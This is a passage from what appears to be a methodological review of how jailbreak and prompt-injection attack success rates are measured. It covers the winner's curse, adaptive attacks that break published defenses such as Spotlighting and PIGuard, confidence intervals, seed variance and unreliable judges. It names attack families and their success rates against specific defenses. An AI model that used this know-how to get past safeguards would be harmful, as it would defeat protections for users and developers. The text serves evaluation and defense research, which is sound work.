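Suppose 36 configurations all have a true success rate of 20%, and a tester runs each on 100 requests, with independent errors. The standard deviation of each measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the highest of the 36 scores will be about 29% on average. A paper that published only this score would overstate the attack's success rate by almost half.

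The other measures would not protect against this. If every request had the same 20% chance of success each time, the union would be almost 100%, and the VSM would be about 0.3 even though no configuration was better than any other.

The overstatement grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of requests. The highest rate among five such configurations would average about 25%, and the highest among 36 run on 1,000 requests each would average about 23%. The overstatement is also smaller when the tester runs every configuration on the same requests, because a request that is hard for one is often hard for the others.

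Chance matters most when the leading configurations have close scores. On Mistral-7B, the two best configurations of the letter-code attack scored 81% and 80%. If their true rates were equal and their errors independent, picking the higher score would overstate the rate by about two points, much less than the gap between 81% and the mean of 15.9%.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks of ability, rather than safety, by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two leaders among 173 models. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

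The same thing happens when developers tune prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for good prompts for 11 open-weight models and scored the candidates on questions about mathematics and law. On average, the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Some of that gap is a real advantage, because the reference is close to an average over all the candidates. When they chose the prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaged over ten random splits, the gap shrank by 0.7 to 0.9 points. That drop is probably a better estimate of how much luck raised the winners' scores.

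Splitting the test set is also the standard remedy for attacks. The tester chooses the configuration on one set of requests and reports its rate on another. In the example of 36 equal configurations, the one that scored highest on the first set by luck would score 20% on average on the second. Splitting makes the reported rate less precise. With half of the 100 requests left for the final test, the standard deviation rises from 4 to 5.7 points.

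Mazeika and colleagues built this remedy into HarmBench, which reserves 100 requests for development and 410 for the final test. Each set has its own judge, so researchers cannot tune an attack to the errors of the judge used in the final test. Collecting new responses to the same requests would be only a partial substitute, because it would remove the luck in the model's random choices but not the advantage of a configuration that happens to suit those requests.

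The winner's curse arises when a tester picks one configuration for its high overall score and then presents that score as its rate on future requests. It does not arise when an attacker chooses a configuration separately for each request. An attacker who tries 36 configurations on one request and succeeds with the last has still succeeded, and the only correction needed is to count the attempts.

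### The argument for the strongest attack

An average over configurations describes an attacker who picks attacks at random, but real attackers can pick the best attack available, such as Mousetrap against GPT-OSS-120B. A company that calls its defense secure is therefore claiming that it withstands the strongest feasible attack, including any that people design after its release.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this argument from computer security. Security testers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power, but many developers test their defenses on a fixed list of attack texts from earlier work. A defense can do well on such a list by recognizing those texts, even if it would miss the same attack worded differently.

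In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or tuned against the particular defense, on 12 published defenses. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12. The rate for Spotlighting rose from about 1% on a fixed test to above 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter meant to detect injected instructions, did better than the other three filters tested, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

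They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the challenges, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants' collective success rate was 100%. The collective rate counts a challenge as beaten if any participant beat it, so it doesn't measure how often a typical participant would succeed.

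The adaptive rates are strong evidence that these defenses are unreliable against a capable attacker, but they are not a basis for ranking the defenses. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test where they could and picked the attack they thought most likely to work, so PIGuard's 71% and MetaSecAlign's 96% were measured under different conditions. The rates also don't show how much protection each defense adds, which would require the rate of an equally well-tuned attack on the same model without the defense.

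The earlier paper *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) shows the effect of adaptation itself. It tested eight defenses in March 2025 on agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, though two of the defenses did not suit the Llama agent. On 100 test cases, the original attack succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent, and most defenses lowered these rates. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both agents.

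Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defenses against attacks optimized on the undefended agent. Against a filter for improbable-looking text, these attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama, compared with 76% and 61% for attacks optimized against the filter. Most of the success at the higher rates therefore came from knowing what the defense was, rather than from optimization alone.

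The Llama agent's 9% rate without defenses comes from a simple fixed attack, while its rate of more than 50% with defenses comes from an optimized one. The increase therefore does not show that the defenses made the agent more vulnerable, since an optimized attack on the undefended agent might also have exceeded 50%. The attackers had complete access to the internals of the agent and the defenses, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. Both models were small and are now old, and Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defenses.

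The maximum over many attacks is also subject to the winner's curse, but for defenses, leaving out a strong attack usually causes a far larger error in the opposite direction. In the examples above, luck raised the highest rate by between a fraction of a point and nine points. Leaving out a strong attack lowered it by more than 90 points for several of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

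A better objection is that a company may not face the strongest possible attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defense was to break. A defense that takes a day of computing to break instead of a minute may stop most attackers, even if an attacker with an unlimited budget would succeed close to 100% of the time. A claim about the strongest feasible attack is meaningful only if it states the attacker's budget and knowledge.

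### How selection can flatter a defense

Attack developers have a reason to publish their highest success rate, and defense developers have a reason to publish the lowest attack success rate they measure. Sampling error biases the lowest measured rate downward, just as it biases the highest upward. If a defense leaves a true attack success rate of 20% on each of five models, and the developers test 100 requests per model, the lowest of the five measured rates will average about 15%. Developers who try several versions of a defense on the test requests and keep the best one create the same bias.

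Chance contributes less to the problem than the choice of model and attack. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) presents RPO, a short text that the developer adds to the prompt to encourage refusals. According to the abstract, RPO reduced the attack success rate to 0% on Llama-2 and 6% on GPT-4 in JailbreakBench. But without any defense, the three attacks in that test succeeded on only 4%, 2% and 0% of requests to Llama-2-7B, so the 0% rate with RPO is almost entirely due to the model's existing resistance.

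The 6% on GPT-4 is more impressive, because the same attack, PAIR, had succeeded 50% of the time without RPO. But the developers had optimized RPO against PAIR. Two other results would have made RPO look like a weak defense if they had been the headline. On HarmBench, where four of the six attacks were new to RPO, the average rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. In JailbreakBench, a set of handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded 70% of the time on Vicuna, down from 79%.

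Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which many developers don't do. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose only from 16% to 20% when the attacker could take RPO into account, and on Llama-2 it stayed at 0%. The following year, Nasr and colleagues reached 96% and 98% with two stronger adaptive attacks on HarmBench. Testing a defense with an adaptive attack therefore guarantees little about its robustness, because a weak adaptive attack can overstate that robustness as much as a fixed one can.

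### Costly adaptive tests and cheap fixed ones

Developers can fairly reply that a strong adaptive test is time-consuming and hard to standardize. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, one run of the less demanding method took about 0.6 hours for each combination of task and goal. Four runs of each of the 80 combinations come to about 192 hours for one target model without any defense. A proper adaptive test would repeat that work for every defense.

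The result also depends on the attacker. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of the weaker GPT-5-mini to write the injections and changed nothing else, the success rate of the general version rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. A standard test would have to fix the attacker model and would become too easy as better attackers appeared.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AutoDojo* to make adaptive tests inexpensive and repeatable. They consider the attacks of Nasr and colleagues neither reproducible nor scalable, because people often helped create them. AutoDojo gives an attacker model six rounds to improve each injection, with the injection's success rate as the only feedback. In June 2026 they reported results for ten defenses and five models.

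Their results confirm that fixed tests can mislead. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard was 0.0% on the fixed test and 28.0% on the adaptive one. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even without a defense, so every defense looked excellent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Qwen3-4B, where attacks rarely succeeded against some defenses on a fixed test but succeeded up to 50.0% of the time when they were adaptive.

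AutoDojo's 28.0% attack success rate against PIGuard is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The target models may explain some of the difference. The attackers also had different information, since Nasr and colleagues let theirs see the filter's confidence score. A standardized adaptive test still gives only a lower bound on the highest rate an attacker could reach, although usually a much better one than a fixed test gives.

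In some cases, AutoDojo's adaptive attack had a lower success rate than the fixed attack, mainly against defenses that the fixed attack already defeated. This happened because Ma and colleagues required every adaptive injection to differ from the ones it started from. A real attacker would have no such rule and would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the relevant one for a claim about a defense.

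Some defenses remain effective under adaptive attack. In AutoDojo, defenses that restrict what an agent may do generally held up better than filters, though the most effective one, CaMeL, also reduced the agent's usefulness most on four of the five models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary results for a defense that works outside the model. Over three runs, the attack success rate was 4.2% on the fixed test and 2.6% under adaptive attack.

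*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well for secrets the developer knows in advance, but it would be much harder to write one for harmful advice, which can take any form.

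These results cannot prove that a defense is secure. As Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defense is only evidence of its security, which is more convincing the harder the testers tried.

Fixed tests are still useful for more modest claims. A high rate on a fixed test is enough to reject a defense without running an adaptive attack. A low rate is evidence of protection against people who copy published attacks unchanged, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value for this reason. Developers can also rerun the same attack texts after every update to check whether an old weakness has returned.

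This last use requires a test that the model sometimes fails. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the leading models have been close to the limit of fixed prompt-injection benchmarks since the fall of 2025. The floor effect there would hide most of a new defense's benefit to these models.

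## Chance variation between requests, runs and seeds

Attack success rates (ASRs) near zero are also hard to measure precisely. If an attack fails on all 50 requests in a test, its true success rate could still be about 7%. Rerunning the test with new random seeds would not solve this, because every run would use the same 50 requests.

### Where chance enters a test

The result of a test can vary by chance in at least five ways, even if the attack, the defense and the target model stay the same:

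| Source of chance | What varies | How to average it out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Which harmful requests are in the test set | More requests |
| Attack search | Which random changes or candidates the attack tries | New runs of the whole attack |
| Target model's sampling | Which words the model picks for its response | More responses per request |
| Judge's sampling | Which verdict the judge gives on a response | More verdicts per response |
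| Residual nondeterminism | Tiny rounding differences in the computation | Repeated runs, even with the same seed |

The sampling of the target model and the judge depends on temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a score z. The software divides each score by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

Probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

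Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities are 94% and 6%, and at 2 they are 67% and 33%. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

A seed fixes the random choices in one run, so a test with a single seed gives only one outcome of the attack's search, the target model's sampling and the judge's sampling. It doesn't show how much the outcome might vary with other seeds. Running more seeds shows this variation, and averaging the results reduces its effect. More seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of requests, correct systematic judge errors or remove differences between models.

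A model often responds differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make its responses identical. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who traced most of this variation to server load, which affects how many requests a server processes together.

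Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Training a model also involves chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models that differed only in their training seed. The most effective attack template changed between training runs 73% of the time (95% interval 65% to 81%). This variation doesn't matter to a company that tests the exact model it will release, but when a defense works by retraining the model, a test of one retrained copy may not show how well the method works in general.

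### Intervals for rates near zero

Many papers calculate a 95% confidence interval from the normal approximation. If p̂ is the measured rate on n requests, this interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

If no attempts succeed, p̂ and the margin of error are both 0. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the attack never works.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the margin from each possible true rate instead of the measured one. It contains every true rate p for which

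|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With no successes, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z² / (n + z²), or about 3.84 / (n + 3.84). The two methods give very different results near zero but almost the same result at 50%:

| Successes | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
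|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 5 of 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |

A defense that let through 7.1% of attacks would still have about a 2.5% chance of stopping every attack in a test of 50 requests. To bring the upper limit on the attack success rate below 1%, a test would need 381 requests with no successful attacks.

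Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several kinds of interval on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which both performed well even on smaller tests.

Their simulations used true rates from 0% to 100%, so the normal interval would do worse in tests of strong defenses. With a true rate of 2% and 100 requests, about 13% of tests would have no successes, and their intervals would all run from 0% to 0%.

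The bootstrap, another common method, draws many new samples from the measured results and takes the range of the resulting rates. It has the same problem, because resampling a list of failures only produces more failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports a bootstrap interval of 0% to 0% for an attack component with no successes.

The bootstrap can also fail when the ASR counts a request as a success if any of many attempts succeeds. *Depth, Not Breadth* simulates 100 requests with 100 attempts each and a 1% chance of success per attempt. The true ASR was 63.4%, but the 95% bootstrap interval contained it in only 4% of the simulated tests. Resampling the attempts can remove a request's only success, but it cannot add one to a request that had none.

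Even a correct confidence interval covers only the sources of chance included in its calculation. Rainbow Teaming failed on all 200 requests to gpt-oss-120b, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 1.9% for its success rate, far below the 22% it reached with a different attacker model.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Telling two low rates apart takes many more requests than most tests have. Suppose the true ASR is 5% with one defense and 2% with another, and testers try each defense on its own random sample of requests. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The approximate number of requests for each defense is

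n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For 5% and 2%, this gives about 585 requests per defense. Other comparisons need very different numbers:

| True rates | Requests per defense |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 195 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 18% and 12% | 550 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 |

The tests of the hypothetical filter (12%) and warning text (18%) used 200 and 100 requests, which would be too few to distinguish those rates even if the tests had otherwise matched. JailbreakBench and HarmBench also have too few requests to distinguish 5% from 2% this way. With 100 requests per defense, the chance of detecting that difference is about one in five. Testing both defenses on the same requests usually requires fewer requests, as a later section explains.

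Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company's o1 model was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues tested this claim for chance variation, using results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they read off a chart. On 313 harmful requests, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude to 247, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). On 250 harmless requests, the figures were 232 and 222, a difference that is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12).

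The public data therefore supported only half of the claim. Beyer and colleagues consider the paper's overall findings sound because OpenAI also used larger internal tests. They treated the two models' results as independent in their calculation, although both models got the same requests, so a paired test might have shown a clearer difference.

Small tests can still detect large effects. Beyer and colleagues accept that 50 requests were enough to show that some adaptive attacks almost always succeed. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 92.9% to 100%.

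### A standard deviation over seeds is not a confidence interval

Some papers report the mean and standard deviation of a test across several seeds, such as 20% ± 2%. This range can be very different from a confidence interval, though readers can easily mistake it for one. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026), a study of coding models, one model solved 11 or 12 of 26 tasks in the first round of each of four trials. The standard deviation was only 0.5 tasks, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.5 to 15 tasks. The model performed consistently on these 26 tasks, but they are too few to show how well it would do on others.

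To see where the gap comes from, suppose that request i has probability pᵢ of success in any one run and that the average over all requests is p. The variance of the ASR in a single run on n randomly chosen requests has two parts:

p(1 − p) / n = (B + W) / n

B is the variance of pᵢ between requests. W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation from run to run on the same request. Averaging S runs reduces only the W term, so the variance becomes (B + W/S) / n. The standard deviation over seeds is about √(W/n), which leaves out B.

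Suppose 10 of 100 requests always succeed, 20 succeed half the time and 70 never do. The ASR averages 20%, with a standard deviation over seeds of 2.2 points. The standard error, which also accounts for variation in the choice of requests, is 4.0 points for one run and 3.5 for the average of five. More runs could not bring it below 3.3 points, but a single run on 200 requests would lower it to 2.8. Testers with a limited budget should therefore usually add requests before seeds.

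This calculation assumes that outcomes vary independently between requests. That assumption fails for an attack that searches for one text to use on every request, because a lucky search raises the success rate on all of them. Repeating the search is much more important for such an attack.

In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) report very small standard deviations across three seeds. They tested 13 models on 159 HarmBench requests, using the plain requests and five attacks, including their own, which replaces words with near-synonyms. The HarmBench classifier was the judge. The standard deviation was zero for 66 of the 78 combinations of model and condition, and 0.296 points for the other 12. A single request changing its outcome in one of the three runs would produce that value.

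This is good evidence that the judge is consistent, which is how Mura and colleagues use it. We can learn little from it about the attacks, because the seeds probably didn't restart their random searches. If a quarter of the outcomes changed between two runs, as in the test by Bayoumi and colleagues, the totals on 159 requests would match only about 6% of the time.

The small standard deviations also don't measure how much the success rates would change with different requests. One attack succeeded on 57.9% of requests to Llama2-7B with a standard deviation of zero, but the 95% Wilson interval is 50.1% to 65.3%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the standard deviation for the same attack and model was 1.8 points, so even the variation between seeds depends on the judge.

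Results elsewhere in the same paper differ from those in the seed test by much more than the variation between seeds. In the seed test, Mura and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 19.5% of requests to Llama3-8B and 49.1% of requests to Phi-3-mini. Elsewhere, these rates are 28.3% and 61.6%.

### How much results change between seeds

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels across their 20 responses. Labels differed across the five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

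Some of this variation came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times to 154 of the requests, but the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on only one of 643. The three-way labels also make the models look less stable than pass-or-fail labels would. When Larsen counted partial compliance as a refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

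Larsen warns that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about a model. This can happen on a single request, but it is much less likely for the overall ASR on 876 requests. Even if 24% of the requests were coin tosses, the standard deviation of the ASR over seeds would be only about 0.8 points, because most of the changes would cancel out. With ten requests, it would be almost 8 points.

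Seeds have a larger effect on attacks that search for weaknesses. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested an automated search for failures in agents based on GPT-4o-mini. Across five seeds, the search found between 0 and 16 failures per configuration, and no configuration was consistently best. The averages seemed to stabilize after three or four seeds. But an average over seeds changes less with each seed added, so this is weak evidence that four are enough.

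The winner's curse also applies when testers choose an attack and report its success on the same seed. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) shows this for text-to-video models. The attack succeeded 46.7% of the time on the seed used to select the prompts but 7.5% of the time on four new seeds, compared with 5.3% for the unaltered requests. Almost all the apparent success therefore came from luck, though the size of the effect may differ for language models.

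### Ten harmful verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis and colleagues studied several sources of chance together in May 2026. They ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which works over several turns of conversation) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each attack with five seeds and used two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges.

Monteuuis and colleagues mainly propose counting an attack as successful only if the judge labels the result harmful on every repeated evaluation. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 of their configurations. For PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that rates based on a single verdict are biased upward.

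This conclusion doesn't follow, because the stricter rule changes the quantity being estimated. If a judge has probability q of labeling a response harmful, the response counts as a success with probability q under one verdict and q¹⁰ under the ten-verdict rule. Suppose every response in a test is truly harmful and the judge recognizes each one 95% of the time. The average ASR would be 95% with one verdict but only 60% with ten, which is further from the true rate of 100%.

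The rule removes most false positives on borderline responses. But testers who only want to reduce the judge's random variation should average the ten verdicts, which doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

Monteuuis and colleagues also argue that a jailbreak that works every time is more dangerous than one that works once. This is a good reason to require a jailbreak to succeed repeatedly across new responses from the target model. Repeated verdicts on the same response measure only the judge's consistency.

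The judge's temperature had the largest effect in their results. At temperature zero, the ASR was the same with one verdict or ten. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo's ASR fell the most, from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts. Papers that use a language model as a judge should therefore report its temperature. Setting it to zero makes the verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate.

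The attack success rate varied by at most 20 points between seeds for most configurations, but by 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, so Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report the seed when they only rank attacks. For exact rates, they recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

The evidence for the first recommendation is weak because the evaluation used only ten requests, so each one changed the success rate by 10 points. All five seeds used the same requests, so a stable order could reflect the choice of requests. Even if the order was stable for these attacks, a 5-point difference between two other attacks could easily reverse with a new seed, because single configurations vary by 20 points between seeds.

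The paper's confidence intervals don't solve this problem. An appendix treats every combination of request and seed as independent and gives the number of requests as 1,000, although JailbreakBench, the source of the requests, has only 100 harmful ones. For an ASR of 80%, the 95% interval would be about 79% to 81% with 5,000 independent results, 67% to 89% with 50 and 49% to 94% with ten. With ten requests and five seeds, the appropriate interval lies between the last two.

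### How often papers report uncertainty

No one seems to have counted how many papers on attacks and defenses report seeds, intervals or repeated runs. The closest figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which used a team of 29 experts to review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced tests for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these papers were not about safety, so the share could be higher or lower for papers on jailbreaks. Beyer and colleagues write that safety evaluations rarely report uncertainty, but they don't give a count.

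Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to report how results vary over repeated complete runs, and to treat differences as merely descriptive without this evidence. A complete run repeats the attack's search as well as the target model's responses and the judge's verdicts, so it captures more of the variation than judging stored responses again. Researchers would still need an interval over requests, which they can calculate from a single run.

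## When judges disagree about success

More requests and more runs cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### Four kinds of judge

A keyword rule searches a response for typical refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Some rules check only the opening words. These rules cost almost nothing and always classify the same text the same way, but they detect only the wording of a refusal. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about detergent, and the rule counted this as a successful attack because the warning didn't open with a refusal phrase.

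A trained classifier, such as the one that comes with HarmBench, is a model trained on human-labeled responses. It can do well on responses like those in its training data and badly on others. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that the classifier Huang and colleagues built for their Generation Exploitation study flagged responses containing only a special marker, such as the one that ends a text. Huang and colleagues had to filter these out.

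A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions for judging. One widely used set of instructions, StrongREJECT, asks whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and how specific (s) and convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

Score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

If a score above 0.5 counts as a success, a response needs at least 7 of the 10 points for s and c.

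Different judge models can produce very different verdicts from the same instructions. Davis and colleagues asked three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters a yes-or-no question about each response. The attack success rate (ASR) of I-GCG, a variant of GCG, was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. They ran the attack separately for each judge, and that judge also guided the attack, so not all of the 82-point gap comes from the final verdicts.

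Human raters read the responses and apply a written definition. Their labels are usually the standard for checking the other three kinds of judge, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Raters also make mistakes, so careful studies use a majority vote or have someone check a sample of the labels.

Davis and colleagues also compared judges with human labels on six kinds of response. These are the shares that a rule based on opening phrases and the three prompted models, on average, got wrong:

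| Kind of response | Opening-phrase rule | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | 5.9% | 13.7% |
| Specific refusal | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0% | 8.8% |
| Incoherent text | 100% | 0% |
| Incomplete harmful answer | 0% | 57.5% |
| Substantive harmful answer | 11.8% | 62.1% |

The phrase rule accepted every piece of gibberish as a success, while the prompted models, on average, missed most of the harmful answers. The averages hide large differences between the three models. Ministral 3 8B counted no generic refusals as successes but missed 82% of the substantive harmful answers. Gemma 4 12B missed 30% of those answers but counted 38% of the generic refusals as successes. Larger models with better instructions would probably make fewer mistakes, but Davis and colleagues did not test any.

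A judge's error rate depends on the mix of responses it scores, which attacks and defenses both change. Some defenses train a model to produce gibberish when it receives a harmful request. Such a defense would look useless under the phrase rule, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it prevented every harmful answer.

### Different definitions and plain mistakes

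Two judges can disagree without either being wrong if they define success differently. Suppose a model answers a request for help with a crime by giving detailed instructions that would not work. A judge that counts any attempt to comply would score this as a success, while one that requires usable help would score it as a failure. Making the judges more accurate would not resolve the disagreement.

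The appropriate definition depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct to be dangerous, whereas a harassing message can do harm just by existing.

The detergent warning, though, is a mistake under either definition. To find such mistakes, testers need human labels that follow one stated definition. Disagreement between two automated judges isn't enough, because it doesn't show which is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues urge caution with published accuracy figures for judges because few jailbreak studies state exactly what counts as a success, so it is unclear what their judges are supposed to detect.

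### One attack in first and last place

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. They used three judging procedures: a keyword rule, the classifier from Huang and colleagues, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. These are the average success rates over the three target models, in percent:

| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Prompted Qwen3-30B |
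|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context attack | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

The low-resource language attack, which translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, ranks first under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the prompted model. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

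The three procedures did not always judge the same response. Four of the attacks, including the translation attack, produced several responses per request. The keyword rule counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier judged only one, which a separate scoring model selected. The prompted model scored all of them and kept the highest score. Part of the gap between 62.7% and 2.7% may therefore come from the choice of response.

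That cannot explain the results for DeepInception, which frames requests as fiction. It produced only one response per request, yet its success rate was 66.0%, 0.0% or 37.3% depending on the judge. The classifier accepted far more of the translation attack's responses than the prompted model did but none of DeepInception's, so it isn't simply the more lenient judge.

The high success rate for persuasive prompts with Qwen3-30B as the judge calls for some caution, because the same model wrote those prompts and nobody had checked its verdicts against human labels in this setting. The table is good evidence that the ranking of attacks depends on the judging procedure, but it doesn't establish which attack is strongest.

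Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable target model and Llama 2 the least under all three procedures. But the ranking for individual attacks could depend on the procedure. Against PAIR, Llama 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models by the classifier's scores (60%, against 44% for Vicuna and 34% for Qwen3) and the least vulnerable by the prompted model's scores (8%, against 34% for Vicuna and 20% for Qwen3).

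Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of models in other work too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

### How errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe how often a judge errs under a given definition. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that the judge labels harmful.

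Suppose each request gets one response, and the true success rate is a. A share a of the responses is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, 1 − a, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models look different. Attacks truly succeed on 50% of requests to each model, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured ASR is nevertheless 46% for model A and 60% for model B. These rates are consistent with the following errors:

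| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more harm on model A and raises more false alarms on model B. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so if a paper reports only that number, readers can't tell whether the judge's errors favor one model.

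Real judges make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues report that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

Even when a judge makes the same errors everywhere, it makes defenses look less effective than they are. The formula gives

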